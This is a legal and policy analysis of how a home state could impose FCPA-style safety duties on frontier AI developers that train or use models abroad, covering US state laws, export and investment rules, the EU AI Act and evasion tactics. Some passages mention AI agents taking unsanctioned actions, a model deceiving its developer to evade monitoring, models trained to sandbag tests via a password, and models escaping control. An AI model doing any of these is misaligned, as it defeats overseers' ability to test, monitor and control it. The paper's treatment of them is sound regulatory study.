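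Few other countries have tried anything similar. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that do not host a frontier developer and found that, by July 2026, none outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Countries like these can hardly use nationality to regulate frontier AI, because the developers are foreign companies. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, have the most to gain from nationality-based jurisdiction.

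### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier developers. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. For conduct abroad, the laws differ mainly in how they connect the developer to the state.

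#### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). It does not explicitly require the developer to have any connection to California, such as being incorporated, having an office or training models there.

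A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, wherever the victims are.

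Read literally, this covers every frontier developer in the world. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because California's courts, like federal ones, presume that laws don't apply extraterritorially. The US Constitution also prevents them from hearing a case against a company with too little connection to the state, which would protect a Chinese developer that does no business there.

These limits matter much less for a developer based in San Francisco. Most of its duties are to write, publish and report things, which it would do, or fail to do, at its headquarters. California would find it harder to apply its law to a developer that broke its own framework abroad, for example by poorly securing an unreleased model in a foreign data centre. The state could argue that executives in San Francisco made the relevant decisions, but might not succeed.

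In practice, SB 53 comes close to a duty imposed by a company's home state, because several of the largest American developers have their headquarters in California. It applies to their foreign training runs, but not on the basis of nationality.

#### New York

Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the state's RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Training a model abroad does not exempt it if the company offers it to New Yorkers, and probably does not if engineers in Manhattan helped to build it. The law does not cover a model that a company trains in Abu Dhabi and uses only in San Francisco.

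New York's limit might protect its law from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which notes that California's law, SB 53, has no such limit. The dormant Commerce Clause is a constitutional doctrine that restricts states from burdening trade with other states, and companies have used it to challenge state laws with effects elsewhere. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. However, that rule depended on sales in California, whereas parts of SB 53 apply to models that nobody sells.

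New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) falls between the other two. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The rest of the law, including the duties on frameworks, incident reports and internal use, has no such limit.

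A court could infer from this difference that the legislature wanted the other duties to apply more widely. The judges in *Hoskins* similarly gave weight to whom Congress had listed and whom it had left out. But Illinois courts apply a presumption against extraterritoriality, and the legislature's silence may not be enough to overcome it.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, large developers must publish frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include records from foreign data centres. Investigators enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) have often struggled to get such records.

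All three states' penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the other two states allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines might not matter to a developer with billions in revenue, though the publicity probably would. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and a federal statute could override the other two states' laws as well.

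### American and Chinese rules that follow nationality

The American rules that rely most clearly on nationality come from national-security law. They are meant mainly to stop Americans from helping foreign rivals, particularly China, and do not require American companies to make their own models safe.

#### Export rules on "US persons"

The Commerce Department's rules on "US persons" apply to people and companies, whereas most export controls apply to goods, software and technology. They require American citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under American law, among others, to get a licence before supporting certain foreign activities, even if no American product is involved. These activities include work on weapons of mass destruction and some foreign military intelligence. In October 2022, the department extended the requirement to support for making advanced chips at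 certain facilities in China.

The Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines, responded by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The rule applied to them personally, even though their employer was Dutch, much as the FCPA applies to an American who works for a French subsidiary.

In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that under these rules US persons might need a licence to support the training of AI models if they knew that a party based in China or certain other countries would use the models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American engineer in Singapore could therefore break the law by helping to train such a model without a licence. An American developer that trained an equally dangerous model in Singapore for its own use would not normally need a licence under these rules.

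#### Limits on investment in Chinese AI

A Treasury Department programme has restricted some American investment in Chinese technology since January 2025, and Congress gave it a statutory basis that December. It bans US persons from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems above a computing threshold, which the original rule set at 10²⁵ operations for most systems. US persons must also notify the Treasury of some investments in companies that develop less powerful systems.

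The programme also covers some joint ventures and new operations in China, so it could stop an American developer from setting up a Chinese subsidiary to train a frontier model. Of the American rules described here, it comes closest to controlling where an American company develops AI.

Its treatment of subsidiaries resembles a compromise in the FCPA. An American parent must take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making an investment that would be illegal for the parent. Control generally means holding more than half the votes, the same threshold Congress set in the FCPA's accounting provisions.

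The ban, however, is based on the investment's connection with China, so an American company could build the same model in Saudi Arabia without violating it.

#### Access to data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 arose from a dispute over e-mails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York held that the Stored Communications Act did not require Microsoft to hand them over, because Congress had not clearly indicated that the law applied abroad. The CLOUD Act amended that law while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Communication and cloud companies must now produce customer data in their control wherever they store it, if investigators have a valid warrant or other order.

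Richardson and colleagues describe such laws as based on nationality and on the protection of the state. The CLOUD Act is slightly broader, because it can also cover a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States. Investigators could use it to get a customer's conversations with an AI model from a server in Ireland, but not to test the model or inspect the data centre. They also need an existing investigation, so the act is mainly useful for enforcing duties that other laws create.

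#### China

Richardson and colleagues report that China also compels its companies to hand data to the government, wherever they store it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. This duty is based on nationality but has little to do with AI safety.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The rules would apparently not cover a Chinese developer that trained a model in Malaysia and sold it only to foreign customers.

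### A model trained abroad and used only inside the company

Laws that depend on sales are weakest before a company sells anything, when some of the most serious risks may arise. A company can use an unreleased model to design its successor, for example, and a model can cause harm during testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions during its evaluations.

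Companies also use their best models internally for some time before releasing them, and might never release some models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate from early 2026 that developers' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones.

Suppose a large developer based in San Francisco trains a model in Abu Dhabi that only its own staff use, for programming and AI research. Nobody in New York or Europe is involved.

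California's law applies to the model. The developer's framework has to cover internal use, and the developer must send the state summaries of any assessment of the resulting risks. If the model deceived the developer to get around its monitoring, and this materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it. It would not have to publish a transparency report until it made the model available to others. The law does not prescribe any particular safety test.

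The Illinois duties on internal use would also apply if a court accepted the broad reading of that law. New York's law would apply only after the company's New York staff began using the model or helped develop it.

The EU AI Act would not apply, because nothing has happened in the Union. If the company opened a Paris office whose researchers used the model, the answer would be uncertain. Pistillo identifies four ways in which the Act could then cover the company's AI system, meaning the model together with the software and tools that let staff use it:

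- The company may have put the system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
- The company may have placed the system on the market, if that phrase includes making it available for use in the company's own business. Pistillo doubts that this is its natural meaning.
- Its staff in Paris may make it a "deployer" located in the Union, since the Act defines a deployer simply as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority.
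- If the system runs abroad but the Paris researchers use its results, its output "is used in the Union".

These arguments cover the system, but the systemic-risk duties apply to the model, and only once the company has placed it on the market. Under a passage in the Act's preamble, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the word "market" to include a company's own offices, and he seems right. Companies can do little with a model until they connect it to other software, so most internal use would meet the condition.

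A developer could raise two substantial objections, each based on an exception that arguably covers automated AI research. The same passage excludes models that a company uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

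The argument would be weaker if staff also used the model to write code for products or do legal work, because research would no longer be its sole purpose. Pistillo concludes that the Act can cover internal use unless the research exemption applies, but he considers the question open. Even on his reading, the Act covers the company because of what happens in Paris. If the company closed that office and kept the model's output out of Europe, its duties under the Act would probably end.

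Training a model in Europe would not by itself bring it under the Act either, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or on the market. A model that the company trained in Finland and used only in California would probably be outside the Act, even though the EU has territorial jurisdiction over the training.

California's safety law covers a model trained abroad and used only inside the company if the developer is large enough and has sufficient ties to the state. But none of the safety laws examined here applies because of the developer's nationality. The United States has no general federal safety statute for frontier developers, so an American company's duties abroad depend on its ties to particular states and on where it uses and sells its models. It is less certain that no Chinese safety law applies because of nationality,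 since Schwab and colleagues left China out of their survey and China often regulates technology through administrative measures that are difficult to track.

| Law | Hook | Conduct abroad that it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Market or use in the EU | Development of models that a company sells in the EU | Models with no sale, use or output in the EU; uncertain for internal use |
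| California SB 53 | None stated; in practice, ties to California | Training and internal use anywhere | Developers without enough ties to California; low penalties |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Foreign training of a model with a New York link | Models with no New York link |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | Activity in Illinois for the disclosure statement; none stated for other duties | Possibly training and internal use anywhere | Courts may limit it to conduct in Illinois |
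| US-person export rules | Mainly nationality | Americans' support for certain foreign weapons, intelligence and chip work | A developer's work on its own models |
| US outbound investment rules | Mainly nationality, plus a link to China | Investment in certain Chinese AI companies and operations | Development in other countries |
| CLOUD Act | US jurisdiction over the provider | Storage of customer data on foreign servers | No duty to make or test models safely |
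| China's generative AI rules | Public services in mainland China | Foreign companies' services to the Chinese public | Chinese developers' models that serve only foreign customers or internal users |

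## How a duty that follows AI developers abroad would work

Few people have worked out how a home state could hold its AI developers responsible for what they do abroad. *Making It Global*, from the advocacy site Extinction Bounties, is one of the few proposals that cite the FCPA as a model. The site wants heavy fines for dangerous AI projects, paid to whoever reports them. *Making It Global* suggests that the United States could fine anyone who operates in the country or does business with Americans, wherever the offence took place. This is mostly market-based jurisdiction, and it resembles later FCPA prosecutions of foreign companies more than the Act's original rule for American ones. The site also warns that risky projects could move to "safe havens" if only one or two countries act.

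A nationality-based duty would need more careful drafting, but most of its parts already exist in laws on other subjects. Suppose an American developer, incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco, wholly owns a company in a Gulf state. The subsidiary rents space in a local operator's data centre and trains a model there with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations, three times the threshold in the American state laws. Only the group's staff use the model, for programming and AI research. The subsidiary's directors formally approved the project, but the parent set its budget and goals.

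### Which companies the duty covers

The parent is incorporated and headquartered in the United States, and a statute should treat either fact as sufficient, as the FCPA's definition of a domestic concern does. If the parent had trained the model through a foreign branch, meaning an office that is not a separate company, that test alone would be enough to cover the training. The sanctions rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) expressly treat an American company's foreign branches as part of the company.

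The subsidiary, however, has the nationality of the Gulf state. American law offers several ways of dealing with that.

In employment-discrimination law, the U.S. Code (2010) presumes that any discrimination by a foreign company is committed by the American employer that controls it. Control depends on how connected the two companies' operations are, whether they share management, whether one controls labour relations for both, and whether they share ownership or financial control. No single factor is decisive, according to the employment law firm Littler.

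The Iran sanctions bind the subsidiary itself. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2012), a foreign company that an American owns or controls may not knowingly do business with Iran that would be illegal for an American. An American owns or controls a company by holding at least 50 percent of it by votes or value, holding a majority of the board seats, or otherwise controlling its actions, policies or personnel decisions. If the subsidiary breaks the rule, its American parent can face a civil penalty. The *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, a specialist commentary, describes the Iran programme as the only one under the main emergency-powers statute that extends most of its prohibitions to such companies.

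The rules on investment in Chinese technology instead require the parent to take all reasonable steps to prevent its subsidiary from making forbidden deals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024) lists what the Treasury considers when it judges those steps, including compliance agreements between the two companies, the parent's use of its voting rights, staff training, documented internal controls, and audits.

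An AI duty could combine the Iran rule's definition of control with employment law's choice of defendant. The parent would then be liable for any frontier model trained by a company it controls, and the American government would not give orders to the subsidiary. A reasonable-steps defence makes sense for bribery, because a salesperson can hide a bribe from head office. It makes less sense for a frontier training run, which a subsidiary could hardly hide because it needs a great deal of money and thousands of scarce chips. The defence would still suit things local staff can conceal, such as a security breach.

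The employment factors would need some adapting to fit AI development. A court could ask who sets the computing budget, who can stop the training, who holds copies of the model and who may use it. In the example, the answer to each question is the parent company in San Francisco.

### What the developer has to do

A company can comply with the FCPA's ban on bribery anywhere by not bribing anyone. An AI duty would mostly require companies to take precautions, which makes it more like the FCPA's accounting provisions. Precautions need staff, equipment and access, so it matters where the company has to take them.

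**Risk assessment** is the easiest duty to carry out from a distance. The parent company could write the assessment in San Francisco before training starts. It should cover the location as well as the model, including whether the host government could demand a copy of the model and who else has access to the building.

The subsidiary would have to test the model for dangerous abilities before the group's staff could start using it. This would fill the largest gap in current law, since California's law does not prescribe any particular test and the EU's duties mostly begin with a sale. Much of the testing could be done remotely from California.

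A statute could not list the right tests, because they change too quickly, but a vague standard such as "adequate testing" would cause other problems. The FCPA's "reason to know" standard, for example, seems to have discouraged honest business until Congress removed it in 1988. A procedure like the FCPA's opinion procedure might help. A developer could send its testing plan to an agency, which would have 30 days to object, a short time compared with how long it takes to prepare and train a frontier model. A court would then presume that a developer who followed an approved plan had complied.

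**Security for the model's weights**, the numbers that encode what it has learned, depends most on the site. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In the example, a local operator employs the guards and maintains the machines, so the parent would have to meet its duty through its contract with the operator. The contract would have to let the parent inspect the site and send in an independent auditor. If the operator refused, the parent would have to choose another data centre. A contract could not stop the host state from seizing the machines, however.

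Developers would have to report incidents to an American agency within a fixed time, whether or not the incidents affected anyone in the United States. If an incident in the Gulf endangered people there, the developer should have to report it to the host government too. That would also make the duty easier to defend locally.

The FCPA also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against a company that is "about to engage" in bribery. A similar power would matter more for AI, because a fine is of little use after a catastrophe. A court could order the American parent to cut off its staff's access to an untested model, and the parent could obey without anyone in the Gulf doing anything.

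### What proves a breach

The FCPA's accounting provisions let the SEC win a civil case without proving a bribe. An AI duty could work the same way by requiring developers to keep records.

The parent would have to keep a record in the United States of each large training run by any company in its group. The record would show where the training took place, how much computing power it used, when the company assessed the risks, what tests it ran and with what results, who approved internal use, and who had access to the weights. If the record showed that staff began using the Gulf model on March 1 and that the subsidiary first tested it on April 20, those two dates would be enough for the agency to prove a breach. It would not need to prove that anyone meant to break the rule or that the model was dangerous. Having no record of testing would also be a breach.

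Criminal penalties should apply only to people who knowingly falsify the records, as they do under the FCPA. Civil penalties should be large enough to deter a frontier developer. The FCPA's bribery ban lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty of only $10,000 from a company, which would be far too small. A percentage of the training run's cost would be harder to treat as a minor expense.

Records can prove that a company tested its model without proving that the tests were any good. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how a developer could train a model to do badly on tests, which the company could still document perfectly. The paper cites research on training language models so that a password in the prompt controls how well they perform on a test, and compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions when they detected a test.

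Independent auditors with access to the model would make it harder to fake tests, and so would paying informants. Extinction Bounties proposes giving the fines to informants, and the SEC already pays people whose information leads to large penalties, including in FCPA cases. Engineers in the Gulf would know whether the tests were genuine, and some might report a sham if the reward were large enough.

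### Changing the company's structure

The developer in the example owns all of its subsidiary, so it would meet almost any test of control. It would be harder to hold responsible if it had arranged its business differently.

#### A minority stake

Suppose the parent sells 60 percent of the subsidiary to the Gulf state's investment fund and keeps 40 percent. It would no longer count as a parent under the investment rules, because the *Parent* definition in the Code of Federal Regulations generally requires more than half the votes or board voting power. It would also fail the Iran rule's ownership and board-seat tests, but it might still control the company's actions or policies.

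The rules for reviewing foreign purchases of American companies define control more broadly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* definition includes power held through a "dominant minority" of the votes and can include power held through board seats, special shares or contracts, whether or not anyone uses that power. If the American company still supplies the engineers and training methods and can stop the project, it should remain fully responsible. If the fund runs the project and the American company only collects dividends, the FCPA's rule for minority owners seems more suitable, which would require the company to use its influence in good faith.

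A broad definition creates uncertainty, which is tolerable in a review before a purchase but less fair in a law that punishes companies afterwards. Developers should therefore be able to ask for a ruling before they invest.

#### A licence to a local partner

The developer could also license its software and an existing model to a Gulf company in which it owns no shares, and that company could then train a more powerful model. A control test would probably not cover this. In 1982 the United States tried to regulate foreign companies because they used American technology under licence. The European Community objected strongly and rejected the argument that licensees had agreed to American rules in their contracts. It accused the American government of using private contracts to get around the limits of its jurisdiction.

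The home state can still regulate the licensor, for example by forbidding it to license frontier technology unless the contract requires the partner to test the model, protect the weights and report incidents. The state would penalise a developer that left out these terms or kept supplying a partner that broke them, but it would not penalise the partner. The Community might have objected even to this, since it disliked governments encouraging such clauses. But a state has a much stronger claim to decide what its own companies supply than to govern their customers.

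This would not work well once the partner had the weights, because ending the contract would not remove them from its computers. Export controls, which require permission before a transfer, would work better for the most capable models.

#### A parent that reincorporates abroad

Suppose the developer creates an Irish company to own the whole group, including the Gulf subsidiary. If the executives stay in San Francisco, the duty still applies, because the Irish company has its headquarters there.

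If the executives really move to Dublin, the American company and the Gulf company become sister companies, and neither controls the other. One possible response is to borrow from tax law. Since 2004, a foreign company that takes over an American one has counted as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 percent of it and the group does little business in its new country. A tax rule in the same Federal Register issue as the Iran rule disregards certain arrangements if "a principal purpose" of creating or funding a company was to avoid tax.

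An AI statute could similarly keep treating the successor as American. This would be easy to justify when a company had moved only on paper. It would be much harder to justify when the company had moved its management and research as well, because other states would see an Irish company managed from Ireland. The United States would then do better to base its jurisdiction on the company's American customers and offices.

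#### Staff who leave

Finally, suppose the developer's best researchers, some of them American citizens, join a Gulf company that has no American owner. The FCPA would still forbid those Americans to bribe foreign officials. But it would be harsh to hold each of them responsible for the company's safety precautions, because a junior engineer cannot order a safety test.

The investment rules are narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids an American to knowingly direct a foreign company's deal if the deal would be illegal for an American. The ban applies to people with real authority, such as executives, who can avoid liability by taking no part in the decision. The law firm Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that Congress wrote the ban into a statute in December 2025 and extended it to deals that Americans have to report. The Treasury's existing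 rules remain in force until it replaces them, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026).

A similar AI duty would cover an American chief scientist who approved the use of an untested model, but not the programmers. It would be hard to enforce against somebody who had moved to the Gulf permanently and kept nothing in the United States. It would not apply to researchers who are not American, and it might lead foreign companies to avoid promoting Americans.

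### Evidence and law in the host state

Investigators will usually want evidence in the Gulf. The FCPA lets the Attorney General demand witnesses and documents "from any place in the United States", which does not cover records on a server abroad. American courts can often order a parent company to produce foreign documents it controls, but local secrecy laws may forbid it to comply.

The duty to keep records in the United States would avoid much of this difficulty. A parent that could not produce its test results in San Francisco would already be in breach, so investigators would not need to visit the data centre to prove it. They would be better placed than bribery investigators, who need evidence about payments that companies have tried to hide. Inspectors would still need the host state's consent to enter the site, and without it they would have to rely on auditors whom the data-centre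 operator had agreed to admit.

Local law might also forbid a precaution. The Gulf state could classify the results of security tests or make it a crime to report an incident to a foreign government. Employment law excuses discrimination only if the host state's law requires it, while the FCPA excuses any payment that the host state's written law allows.

The FCPA permits payments that are lawful under the host country's written law. This defence barely weakens the bribery ban, because hardly any country's written law allows officials to take bribes. The same defence would defeat a duty to test AI models, because training a model without testing it is legal almost everywhere. The defence in US employment law, which applies when complying would break local law, is much safer, since few laws forbid a company to test its own model.

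Even this exception could be abused, because a host state that wanted to attract developers could pass a secrecy law for their benefit. An employer that needs workers in a country has to accept its laws, but a developer has more choice about where to train a model. The statute could therefore require the parent to check for conflicts before training starts, and to train elsewhere if it finds one. If the host state passed such a law during training, the exception would cover only the step the law forbids. The parent would still have to stop its own staff from using the model until it could show that it had tested the model.

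### Foreign protest and the Soviet pipeline

The dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline is the best-known example of what can go wrong when a state regulates its companies' foreign subsidiaries. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to it. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for compressors that West European companies were supplying to the pipeline, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

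Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees on June 18, 1982. According to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019), European companies began to comply because they did not want to lose American business, but their governments then ordered them to ignore the ban. In late August, France threatened to take over the factory of Dresser-France, an American company's subsidiary, and deliver the equipment itself. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), a Dutch court also ordered an American-owned company to fulfil its contract despite the ban.

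The United States barred the companies that delivered from American trade, which also hurt their American business partners. Members of Congress considered reversing the sanctions, and Reagan dropped them on November 13, less than five months after extending them. American exporters then had more trouble selling to European companies, which feared another embargo.

The Gulf example differs from the 1982 pipeline dispute in ways that favour the United States. The duty would apply to the parent company, and the European Community accepted that a state's rules for its own nationals will sometimes overlap with the host state's rules. It would also apply equally to training in California. Europeans were angry in the pipeline dispute partly because Reagan wanted them to give up contracts while American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. The duty would usually require precautions, whereas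 the pipeline rules made subsidiaries break contracts that their host governments wanted them to keep.

The last difference would disappear if the tests found a serious danger and an American court ordered the parent to shut the model down. A Gulf government that had invested in the project might react as France did. France would have secured some compressors by taking over Dresser's factory, but a government that seized the data centre could get the model itself. This is a good reason to agree with the host state in advance on what happens in an emergency. Nephew also recommends more consultation before the United States imposes broad sanctions.

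The Iran rule of 2012 applied to foreign subsidiaries much as the pipeline rules had, but it is still in force. European governments had their own sanctions on Iran at the time, so they had less reason to object. After the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the European Union, which still supported it, barred companies incorporated in Europe from complying with the American sanctions. Allies seem to tolerate American control over foreign subsidiaries when they agree with its purpose.

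### Whether developers would move to escape

Companies can avoid a rule by changing whatever makes it apply to them. Yew and colleagues examine how they might do this under the EU AI Act while following the letter of the law but defeating its purpose. Several of the tactics depend on geography. A company could run its model outside the Union and have an employee there use the results to make decisions about Europeans, then argue that the output was not used in Europe. It could also train its model abroad to weaken the effect of European copyright rules.

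A duty based on nationality would block these tactics, because it would not matter where the servers or customers were. It would be less help against the others:

| Tactic | Effect on a nationality-based duty |
|---|---|
| Keep the model off a regulated market | None |
| Move servers or training abroad | None |
| Describe commercial work as scientific research | Succeeds if the duty exempts research |
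| Use a large model to train a smaller one below the threshold | Succeeds unless the threshold counts both |
| Make a partner legally responsible | Depends on the test of control and the licensing rules |
| Move the company itself abroad | Can succeed if management moves too |

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they have found little evidence so far of companies avoiding the Act, and they rely mostly on examples from other fields. In a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law, for example, Google argued that the law did not apply because its conduct had taken place on remote servers. The judge let the case continue because people had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois. Courts will not necessarily accept an argument about geography just because it fits a law's text.

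They also cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. A cost of €400,000 would be trivial for a frontier developer, which would be more likely to move because of delays or because it feared an order to stop using a valuable model.

Moving would still be expensive. A foreign company can give up its American stock listing without moving any of its business, but an American developer would have to relocate the executives who run it, and probably many of its researchers. If it kept selling to American customers, it would still have to follow American rules on what it sells. A developer that used its best models only internally would lose less by leaving.

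### When the host state has no such duty

Bribing an official is a crime almost everywhere. When the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) forbade Americans to bribe foreign officials in the 1970s, the host states where American companies were paying bribes had already outlawed them, so those states could hardly defend the payments. An AI duty, by contrast, would require precautions that neither the host state nor, in most cases, its neighbours require.

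Countries often help each other investigate only if the conduct is a crime in both. Members of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention can easily meet this condition in bribery cases. But an executive in the Gulf who let staff use an untested model would probably have committed no crime there, so the local authorities would be unlikely to hand over the executive or the evidence.

The duty would also be harder to justify to the host state's citizens than a ban on bribery, which protects them from corrupt officials and is already part of their own law. A Gulf government might see an American testing requirement as a way to delay a project it had chosen and perhaps paid for.

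The United States imposes some duties on its companies abroad that host states do not share, but their effects are usually narrower. Its employment-discrimination law, for example, expressly excludes foreigners who work abroad, so it does not cover most of a host state's workforce. A duty on the Gulf subsidiary would affect local engineers, a local data-centre operator and possibly a local investor.

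The best reply is that the harm might not stay in the host state. If thieves stole the Gulf model's weights, or the model escaped its developer's control, the victims could be anywhere, while the host state would have received the investment. The duty therefore protects the home state's own people as well as people in other countries, and the home state has a stronger interest in its companies' AI projects than in most of their other business abroad. This is a good argument for the duty, but it would not by itself persuade the local police to collect evidence.

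Host states would be more willing to share some parts of the duty than others. A Gulf government has its own reasons to want a data centre protected against theft and to hear about dangerous incidents on its territory. It may see less benefit in tests that delay a model's use inside the company. A home state could start by negotiating agreements on security and incident reports, and ask the host state to write those requirements into its own law. The United States could offer export licences in return, because the Gulf states need them to import the most advanced chips.

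## Whether the bribery precedent holds for AI

The ban on foreign bribery probably cost American companies some business, though not much, and other governments adopted similar bans twenty years later. An American duty on frontier AI developers might have similar results, depending on how much American developers lost to foreign competitors while the duty applied only to them, and on whether other governments had reasons to adopt it.

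### The rivals are mostly American

In 1977, American companies bidding abroad often faced European or Japanese rivals whom the bribery ban did not cover, whereas an American frontier AI developer's closest rivals are also American. A federal statute would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so even if no other country joined, it would come close to uniform regulation, with Chinese developers as the main exception. This seems to be the most important difference between the two cases, and it favours the AI duty.

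How much the exception matters depends on how burdensome the duty is, how quickly Chinese developers could take the business, and whether the United States could impose the duty on them too.

Writing risk assessments and keeping records should cost a frontier developer little. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a paper from an American think tank, objects that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a year's work for 355 engineers. But Meta employs tens of thousands of people, and the act is a competition law that forces it to change its products. A requirement to wait could cost developers far more than these paperwork requirements.

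### A 60-day wait before using a new model

Developers now use their latest model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way. He wants to prevent models from improving their successors faster than people can keep control of them.

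An example with invented numbers shows what a 60-day wait might do. Two American developers are equally advanced, and a Chinese developer is 180 days behind them. Each needs 180 days to build a new model with the help of its latest one. In the worst case, a developer cannot work on the next model during the wait, so that model takes 240 days.

| Who has to wait | First American developer against the second, after three new models | First American developer's lead over the Chinese one, after one new model | The same lead after three new models |
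|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Level | 180 days | 180 days |
| First American developer only | 180 days behind | 120 days | None |
| Both American developers | Level | 120 days | None |
| All three | Level | 180 days | 180 days |

A developer that waits alone loses 60 days to its American rival with every new model. If the law covers both, they stay level and only the Chinese developer gains on them, catching up after three models, or about two years.

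The worst case is too pessimistic, because a developer can keep working with its previous model during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. So a developer that gave up all AI help for 60 days would still do about 30 days' worth of work. It would lose 30 days per model, and the American lead in the example would last for six models, or about three and a half years. If the previous model lets the developer do 45 days' worth of work, the lead lasts for twelve models, or more than six years.

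These estimates assume that AI's contribution stays the same. If models come to do nearly all the research, and each is much better at it than the last, a developer will lose almost the full 60 days each time. The wait would then cause the longest delays at the stage its supporters want it for.

A rule that only delayed sales would harm the developer less, because it could keep using the model for research. Its lead in the market would shrink by 60 days once and then stay the same. In the example, customers would still get the American model 120 days before the Chinese equivalent. A company with a much better product could likewise stay competitive despite the FCPA's restrictions.

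The waiting period that Anthropic has adopted on its own lasts only 14 days, which is some evidence of how hard it is for a company to accept a burden alone. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributes the difference to competitive and investor pressure. This fits the theory of discriminatory regulation, which predicts that a company will accept a much lighter burden alone than along with its rivals. Competition may not explain all of the difference, because Amodei also says that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the waiting period.

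Some of the lost time is useful. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

### How quickly customers could switch

The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, though ITIF argues the gap is narrowing. Customers can also change suppliers much faster than in the industries that worried Congress in 1977. An airline that has bought a fleet is committed for many years, while a company can often replace one AI model with another in weeks.

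In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model that anyone could download and run on their own computers. Within two months, according to a RAND study cited by ITIF, Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3 percent to 13 percent, with the largest gains in developing countries.

However, those users seem to have moved to DeepSeek for its price and openness. They did not leave because of an American safety law, since there was no federal one. The episode does show that customers can move quickly, but customers content with a cheaper model that is months behind the best have little reason to care whether the best American model arrives 60 days late. A delay is most likely to drive away customers who need the strongest model available, and Chinese developers cannot yet offer them one.

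A home state can drive customers away more directly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Foreign companies that relied on those models had reason to look for suppliers whose governments could not do the same. European companies became warier of American suppliers for similar reasons after the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982. A testing duty with published rules seems much less harmful to business than a power to cut off customers without warning.

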